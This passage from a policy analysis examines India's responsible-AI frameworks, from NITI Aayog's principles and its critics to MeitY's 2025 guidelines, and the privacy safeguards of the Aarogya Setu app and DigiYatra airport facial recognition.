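- an expert in the sector, who would also evaluate the complaints process
- a lawyer
- at least one social scientist or ethicist
- at least one representative of the system's users or others with a stake in it

No committee member could have a conflict of interest. In the food subsidy example, someone from the villages could have sat on the committee while the state was still deciding whether to buy the system.

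The final Part 2 replaced the committee with a suggestion that an "institutional mechanism" similar to an expert advisory committee "may be formulated", depending on the project. Its possible members are all experts, and the whistleblower protection and the duty to record each review were dropped. Ethics committees still appear in Part 1's voluntary guide and in Part 2's advice to research institutions. Replacing the committee may have been a response to the worry about slow procurement, but it removed the most concrete safeguard in either version.

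The draft was also stricter on companies. For high-risk uses, it allowed the government to require either a declaration of compliance or an independent audit, depending on the risk. The final text still lets the government impose responsible practices in such cases but mentions external audits only as an option for companies.

### What the critics changed

The Centre for Internet and Society, which had criticised the 2018 strategy, got the clearest results from commenting on the first draft of the principles. *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* (Mohandas, Basu and Tandon, 2020), dated 14 August 2020, praised the draft for starting from constitutional rights but argued that avoiding harm was too narrow a goal and that designers should make AI "enable fundamental rights". The draft, NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), had based its principles on AI being "used beneficially", whereas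 the final version bases them on designing AI "in a manner that enables fundamental rights". NITI Aayog did not credit the centre, but the wording is so close that coincidence is unlikely.

Mohandas and colleagues also objected that the draft confused the users of a system with the people it affects. When police use facial recognition, for example, the officer is the user, but the person in front of the camera has the most to lose. NITI Aayog corrected this too. The draft considered whether "users" could understand a decision, while Part 1 refers to "relevant stakeholders" and explains that these include auditors, regulators and people affected by the decision.

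The centre's more demanding requests were less successful. It wanted a moratorium on AI in areas such as policing and the courts until the effects were known, but the final papers propose sandboxes and closer scrutiny instead. It also wanted contracts for public-private partnerships to settle liability, how often audits would take place and when a company might have to disclose source code. Part 2 clearly covered only liability. The centre had also said it was unclear where ethics committees would fit into Indian government, and NITI Aayog responded by dropping most of the detail about them.

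The Centre for Communication Governance, at National Law University Delhi, sent NITI Aayog comments in September 2020 and drew on them in a later submission to the telecommunications department. In that submission, *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, Kakkar and Singh argued that government should meet a higher standard than companies when its AI affects citizens' rights, because it can deny benefits or liberty to so many people. Part 2's procurement condition partly achieves this, but it would not cover a system that a department built for itself.

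Kakkar and Singh also recommended model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs in different conditions. Part 1 describes them in an appendix but does not require them. Their recommendation of human oversight appears in the self-assessment guide, for decisions with a high potential for harm. They also proposed an AI ombudsperson to whom people could take complaints, but neither paper has an equivalent. This is a serious gap because the principles repeatedly promise redress but leave each organisation to handle complaints about itself.

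The enforcement draft also drew objections from the Internet Freedom Foundation, whose *Going beyond hashtags* called for strong regulation of private companies and restrictions on certain uses of AI. Part 2 kept self-regulation for low-risk uses and did not ban any uses of AI.

The Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, published its critique after Part 2, too late for NITI Aayog to answer it in the text. It called the approach creditable but identified three omissions, the most important being a scale of risk. The European Commission had proposed one in April 2021, and Satish and Syal described it in an appendix without adopting it or offering another. NITI Aayog had known about the problem, since it had asked the public in its enforcement draft to suggest a way to identify high-risk uses.

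The foundation's second point was that Part 2 gave no route to compliance for systems already in use, such as the facial recognition that some schools in Delhi and Tamil Nadu used to take attendance. This was largely right, since operators of such systems could use Part 1's guide but were not required to. Its third point, that the Council lacked membership criteria, needs some qualification. Part 2 listed the kinds of expertise required but gave no method for choosing the experts or keeping them independent.

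### What India adopted instead

The government does not appear to have set up the Council. No announcement of it has been found, and later government plans give similar work to other bodies. Defining high-risk AI was therefore left undone, as was updating the principles, for which Part 2 had recommended a permanent custodian.

India's next general framework, the India AI Governance Guidelines, came from MeitY. A committee that MeitY had appointed in July 2025 drafted the guidelines, and the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced them in a press release on 5 November 2025. A news agency report from October 2026 wrongly dates their release to "earlier this year".

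The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) also have seven principles, called sutras. Trust comes first, followed by People First, Accountability, Fairness & Equity, Innovation over Restraint, Understandable by Design, and one that combines safety, resilience and sustainability. The matching number is probably a coincidence. According to Roy Chowdhury, a lawyer at the Indian firm JSA, the drafting committee developed the sutras from a report by the central bank's FREE-AI Committee on AI in finance.

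Much of the content still overlaps. Accountability is in both lists, Understandable by Design is similar to transparency, and Fairness & Equity combines NITI Aayog's principles of equality and non-discrimination. Privacy has no sutra, perhaps because India had passed a data protection law in 2023. Innovation over Restraint has no counterpart in Part 1. MeitY's committee made a preference for innovation one of its principles, whereas NITI Aayog had sought to balance innovation against protection.

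NITI Aayog had wanted a single council to coordinate policy and supply expertise. The Guidelines instead rely on an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute, whose work is to include risk frameworks and incident reporting, according to BestMediaInfo's *MeitY’s new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework*. By April 2026 the government had formed an Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group. Aryan's (2026) *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* reported that this group was preparing to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers.

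One part of NITI Aayog's plan, leaving AI to each sector's regulator, is happening in practice. On 30 October 2026 the telecommunications regulator, TRAI, published draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecommunications. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) discusses them as a possible roadmap for the country. There is no evidence that TRAI was acting on Part 2, and regulators had issued AI rules before NITI Aayog recommended this approach.

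Like NITI Aayog's papers, the Guidelines are not legally binding, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only if another law covers what it did. But MeitY, unlike NITI Aayog, administers India's information technology law and can issue binding rules under it. On 8 October 2026 its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he wanted a "techno-legal solution" because he thought legislation alone could not govern AI. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation.

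## Privacy safeguards in the contact-tracing app and in airport facial recognition

Nobody had to follow the seven principles, so their practical value depends on what officials do when they build something. Two systems connected with NITI Aayog offer some evidence. Aarogya Setu, the contact-tracing app whose development Kumar led, came out ten months before Part 1 and was not mainly an AI system, but his detailed defence of it shows how he argued for a public technology that collected sensitive data. DigiYatra, which uses facial recognition to let air passengers through airport checks, came later, and NITI Aayog used it as a test case for the principles. The main questions for each system are what data it collects, on what legal basis, for how long, and who can check.

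### The Supreme Court's privacy test

In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court found a right to privacy in Article 21. NITI Aayog's facial recognition paper, *Responsible AI for All* (2022), lists three conditions the state must meet to restrict that right: a valid law must permit the restriction, the state must have a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be proportionate to that aim. In 2018 the court explained that a proportionate measure must be a suitable way of reaching a legitimate goal, must have no equally effective but less restrictive alternative, and must not affect the person excessively. Deb (2020), in *Privacy prescriptions for technology interventions on Covid-19 in India*, a working paper for the Internet Freedom Foundation, counts safeguards against abuse as a separate requirement, as one of the judges did in 2017.

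Consent complicates the test because, if people freely agree to hand over their data, the government can argue that it is not restricting their privacy at all. The case for both systems relies on this argument, so it depends heavily on whether people could really refuse.

### What Aarogya Setu collected

Kumar told Gadgets 360, an Indian technology site, that work on the app began on 16 or 17 March 2020. The government launched it on 2 April. The official developer was the National Informatics Centre (NIC), MeitY's computing agency, but volunteers from industry also took part. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer at Trilegal, drafted the privacy policy and terms of use, according to MediaNama.

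SFLC.in's *Aarogya Setu Privacy Policy* goes through the version of 12 April clause by clause. Users registered with their name, phone number, age, sex, profession and recent travel, which the app sent to a government server along with their location. The server gave each user a digital ID. When two users came within Bluetooth range, their phones exchanged IDs and recorded the time and place. Each phone also logged its own location every 15 minutes. These records stayed on the phone unless the user tested positive, reported symptoms suggesting infection, or was rated "yellow" (high risk) or "orange" (moderate risk) by the app's self-assessment. The phone then uploaded them to the server, which used them to work out who else might be infected.

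The digital ID was an improvement. Deb's paper, dated a day before the new policy, had criticised the app for exchanging users' personal details between phones with no mention of a temporary ID to hide them. Deb also noted that Singapore's app, TraceTogether, collected far less data.

It was doubtful that the app could work at all. People involved in its early development had said that at least half the population would need to download it, but according to Deb, more than two thirds of Indians did not have a smartphone. By July 2020 the app had been downloaded 127.6 million times, according to Arun's *India's Contact Tracing App Is a Bridge Too Far*. That is less than a tenth of the population. The app may still have been useful in cities where many people had it, but under the Supreme Court's test the government would have had to show that it was.

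### Kumar's account in April 2020

Kumar made four main claims to Gadgets 360, which also put them to Sidharth Deb and to Prasanth Sugathan, SFLC.in's legal director.

Kumar said of the contact-tracing app, "We don't use location on an individual basis," and added that a user's location went to the server only if the user was infected or at high risk. He said the app needed GPS to find new hotspots and the direction in which the infection was spreading. Sugathan replied that the data remained linked to a phone number and therefore to a person. The policy in force supports Sugathan, and Kumar's description fits only the hotspot maps. The policy provided for uploading location at registration and with every self-assessment, whatever the result, and it allowed the whole log to be uploaded once a user was at moderate risk. If a user tested positive, officials could map the places the person had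 visited over the past 14 days and, where they needed more accuracy, connect that map to the person's registration details.

His second claim was that a "kill switch" deleted data from the phone after 30 days and from the server after 45, or after 60 for people at risk. The policy did set these periods, but it had large exceptions, and the 60 days began only when an infected person had been declared cured. Registration details stayed on the server for as long as the account existed, and at first the app had no button for deleting an account. Kumar said the government had no plans to let users delete their own data, though it later added an option to delete the account. Deb objected that the wording gave officials room to keep data, and Sugathan said it was unclear whether the kill switch applied to data on the server.

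Third, Kumar said that the government intended to publish the source code but would need time. He argued that Singapore, which had published its code, was a poor comparison because it had only five million people. Gadgets 360 observed that he did not explain why population mattered. The terms of use also prohibited reverse engineering, so researchers could not lawfully examine how the app worked. The government dropped that ban in May, as SFLC.in's *Aarogya Setu* records, and released code later that month. Arun reports that activists called the release "open-washing" because the published code was not the version in use and the server code had not been updated for weeks. The server code was more important because Kumar's assurances about aggregation and deletion mostly concerned what happened on the server, and nobody could confirm them by reading the code on the phone.

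Kumar called the app "a temporary solution to a temporary problem". In the same interview, he confirmed plans to add artificial intelligence, directions to nearby distribution centres and remote healthcare. Deb pointed out that these plans conflicted with purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose should not serve another. Both men were partly right. According to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Protocol for Aarogya Setu Data* (2024), an answer to Parliament, the government ended contact tracing and deleted the tracing data, effective 1 April 2021. The app continued as a general health app connected to the national digital health programme.

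### The order to use it and the rules that followed

On 1 May 2020 the central government made the app mandatory. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, published a statement objecting that making employers responsible for their staff's use of the app had "made a mockery of the consent principle". MediaNama reports that the government made the app voluntary again on 17 May after heavy public pressure. Many people still had little choice. Arun lists gyms, residents' associations and some courts that required it, and the government kept requiring it of its own employees for a time.

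The first detailed rules on the data came on 11 May, almost six weeks after launch. *The Aarogya Setu Data Access and Knowledge Sharing Protocol, 2020* limited use of the data to the health response, made the NIC responsible for it and provided for penalties under the Disaster Management Act of 2005. The protocol would lapse after six months unless officials extended it. The government argued that the protocol had a legal basis because a group of officials set up under that Act had issued it. Arun objected that executive orders and policies governed the app, which had no law of its own. This is a serious problem under the legality requirement, because the 2005 Act is a general law on disasters and Parliament had never debated the tracking of people's movements.

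The protocol also allowed the NIC to keep data longer than Kumar had described. The NIC could "ordinarily" keep contact, location and self-assessment data for up to 180 days, and longer if a review recommended it. If a healthy user's phone recorded and uploaded data on 1 June, the privacy policy required the server to delete it by 16 July, but the protocol allowed the NIC to keep it until 28 November. Eurasia Review's *Aarogya Setu, Data Security, And The Right To Privacy* pointed out this conflict and noted that the NIC had to record whom it shared data with only "to the extent reasonable".

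About six months later the journalist Saurav Das used freedom of information requests to find out how the protocol was working. The Quint (2020) reported the NIC's replies:

- Asked who had received data, the NIC listed the categories of bodies that could receive it, not the bodies that had.
- It had no model security practices for recipients and left security to them.
- It called questions about auditing "inapplicable" to data shared with government bodies, although the protocol made no such exception.
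- The expert committee that was to decide how to anonymise data for researchers was still being set up.

These replies show that officials either had not put the main checks in place or would not describe them, but they do not show that anyone misused the data. In its 2024 answer, the health ministry said that only authorised health officials had access, but it mentioned no outside audit of the access or the deletion. The NIC was running the system, not Kumar, so these failures are weak evidence about him, and his statements in April are a better guide. He took privacy seriously enough to cite specific limits, but he asked the public to trust them before anyone outside government could verify them.

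### Verifying a face and searching for one

NITI Aayog published the facial recognition paper as a draft in November 2022. Its acknowledgements credit Saurabh Thukral and Rishabh Bezbaruah of NITI Aayog and four researchers at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank. They do not mention Kumar. The Caravan's *From Aadhaar to Aarogya Setu, Vidhi's questionable role in technology-related policy making* (2020) reported that Vidhi's founder, Arghya Sengupta, was among those identified as involved in developing Aarogya Setu, the contact-tracing app.

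Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, turns its distinctive features into a set of numbers, and compares those numbers with stored ones. In one-to-one verification, it compares a face with a single stored picture to confirm a claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone. In one-to-many identification, it compares a face with a gallery of pictures to find out who the person is. Police mostly use identification, often on people who do not know that a camera is scanning them.

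Facial recognition produces far more wrong matches when it compares a face with a large gallery than when it compares it with one person's face. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, an impostor trying to unlock a stranger's phone will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. A police camera using the same system to compare one passer-by with a gallery of a million other people will produce about ten wrong matches.

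NITI Aayog divided the dangers into design risks and rights risks. The design risks include poor lighting, ageing faces, untrained operators, hackers, and small changes to an image that fool the software. Bias is a particular concern in India because studies have found different error rates for Indian men and women, and systems developed abroad may use categories that do not fit India's many communities. It can also be hard to decide who is to blame, as in the Uber crash, because different organisations may build, train and run the system.

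The main rights risk is "purpose creep", in which an agency collects faces for one purpose and later uses them for another. This can hurt people who never signed up for facial recognition. If an agency reuses a database of official photographs to identify faces, the software can mistake a stranger for someone in the database, who may then have to answer for what the stranger did.

### DigiYatra as a test case

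DigiYatra passengers enrol through an app using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, and keep the resulting travel credential on their own phones. At the airport, cameras check their faces in place of repeated document checks. Passengers who do not enrol can still show papers to a security officer. The Digi Yatra Foundation, a non-profit company, has run the programme since 2019.

NITI Aayog was assessing a project that it had helped create. In 2021 the foundation asked it to find a start-up to build the system, and NITI Aayog ran a competition for this with Amazon Web Services and the Atal Innovation Mission. The organisers gave entrants 11,157 images of 1,000 people, some in disguise, to train and test their software. NITI Aayog's involvement may explain why it praised DigiYatra's published policy as "a strong positive", though its specific findings were more critical.

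| Issue | DigiYatra's policy | What NITI Aayog recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Airports delete facial data 24 hours after departure, but can change this setting for security reasons | Time limits for every type of data, with an ethics committee defining the exceptions |
| Sharing with the state | Any security or government agency can receive passenger data under the protocols of the day | Written protocols that meet the Supreme Court's test |
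| Commercial services | Cab companies and others can receive data if the passenger consents | Consent by opting in, which passengers can withdraw at any time, and binding terms for the companies |
| Audits | "Independent teams" and government agencies assess security and privacy | A clear statement of who the auditors are, including some from outside government |
| Complaints | A channel for complaints about airlines and travel agents | A complaints process for DigiYatra itself, with a right of appeal |

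The first two rows show the most serious gap. The 24-hour rule is much stricter than anything Aarogya Setu had, but it protects passengers very little if an agency can get a copy of the data before the airport deletes it or have the airport postpone the deletion. NITI Aayog noticed both powers and asked for rules on how officials should use them, but did not recommend removing either.

NITI Aayog reasoned that a voluntary scheme rests legally on an agreement with the passenger, and that the Supreme Court's conditions would apply if DigiYatra became mandatory. As a company, the DigiYatra Foundation must also follow 2011 rules that treat biometric data as sensitive. Those rules don't bind government departments, so they gave Aarogya Setu users no protection against the NIC.

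For facial recognition in general, NITI Aayog recommended that agencies publish error rates for different groups of people, that software give no answer when its confidence is too low, and that a human review doubtful cases. It also recommended that each agency using the technology have an ethics committee with "adequate autonomy" and that people be able to take complaints to an ombudsman, two ideas that had fared badly in 2021.

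### Criticism and a quieter final version

The Internet Freedom Foundation complained mainly that NITI Aayog had not dealt with the threat from police use, MediaNama reported. The criticism is fair. NITI Aayog did discuss policing and warned that misidentification could lead to "gross violations" of life and liberty, but it chose an easy test case, in which passengers volunteer and the worst likely result of an error is a delay at the gate. The planned national police system appears only in an annex. The paper's introduction also states that facial recognition should never be mandatory, a rule that no police force could follow when searching a crowd for a suspect, and a later passage exempts urgent surveillance from the duty to inform the public. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI, 2025) recalled that it had broadly supported the recommendations while asking for further safeguards.

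The final version, published in April 2024 as the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's research paper *Responsible AI for All*, is weaker on the law. It carries a disclaimer that NITI Aayog had paid for the study but was not responsible for its findings. The draft had called for a data protection law with a regulator, penalties and limits on state agencies, including the police. The final version replaces all this with one sentence about MeitY's involvement in establishing a data protection framework. The annex on rights no longer has its section on people who never enrolled. Its improvements include a call to settle who is liable for harm and an admission that nobody had yet properly assessed whether DigiYatra improved service.

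A sentence on the Supreme Court's test contains a mistake that remained through every revision. Read literally, it means that applying the test directly would conflict with responsible AI, which is the opposite of the surrounding argument.

### DigiYatra under the data protection law

DigiYatra opened at three airports in December 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Stalking-horse report on facial recognition in Indian airports draws arrows*, and had reached 24 by early 2025. The 2024 paper still put the number at three. It also referred to a "prospective" data protection law, although Parliament had passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023.

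The Act requires consent to be free, specific and informed, lets people withdraw it, and makes organisations erase data they no longer need. It also creates a Data Protection Board that can impose fines. But the government did not publish the detailed rules until November 2025, and its timetable delayed most of the duties until May 2027. Under that timetable, DigiYatra's passengers had to rely mainly on the 2011 rules throughout 2025 and 2026.

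Even in full force, the Act will fall short of what NITI Aayog sought in 2022. It has no special category for sensitive data, so a scan of someone's face gets the same basic protection as an email address. The central government can also exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. This leaves the weakest point in DigiYatra's policy, the sharing of passenger data with security agencies, largely to the government's discretion. DigiYatra may also be harder for outsiders to check than Aarogya Setu. Das learned what he did about Aarogya Setu because the NIC is a public authority and has to answer information requests, which the non-profit company that runs DigiYatra may not have to do.

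### What the app would have needed

At launch, Aarogya Setu would not have met most of the facial recognition paper's recommendations. NITI Aayog asked agencies to assess risks before choosing a supplier, publish how a system works, and have independent auditors examine it before and during use. The app had no published design document, its code was secret, and its terms prohibited the kind of testing an auditor would do. No ethics committee oversaw it. NITI Aayog also called for a clear account of who is responsible for harm, but the app's terms excluded government liability even for unauthorised access to users' data. The app named a grievance officer, but users had no separate body to appeal to.

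Kumar's team had about two weeks to build the app during a pandemic, and a full audit would have delayed it. Other safeguards would have taken almost no time. The government could have set an end date for the app, promised that nobody would have to use it, and allowed researchers to test it from the first day.
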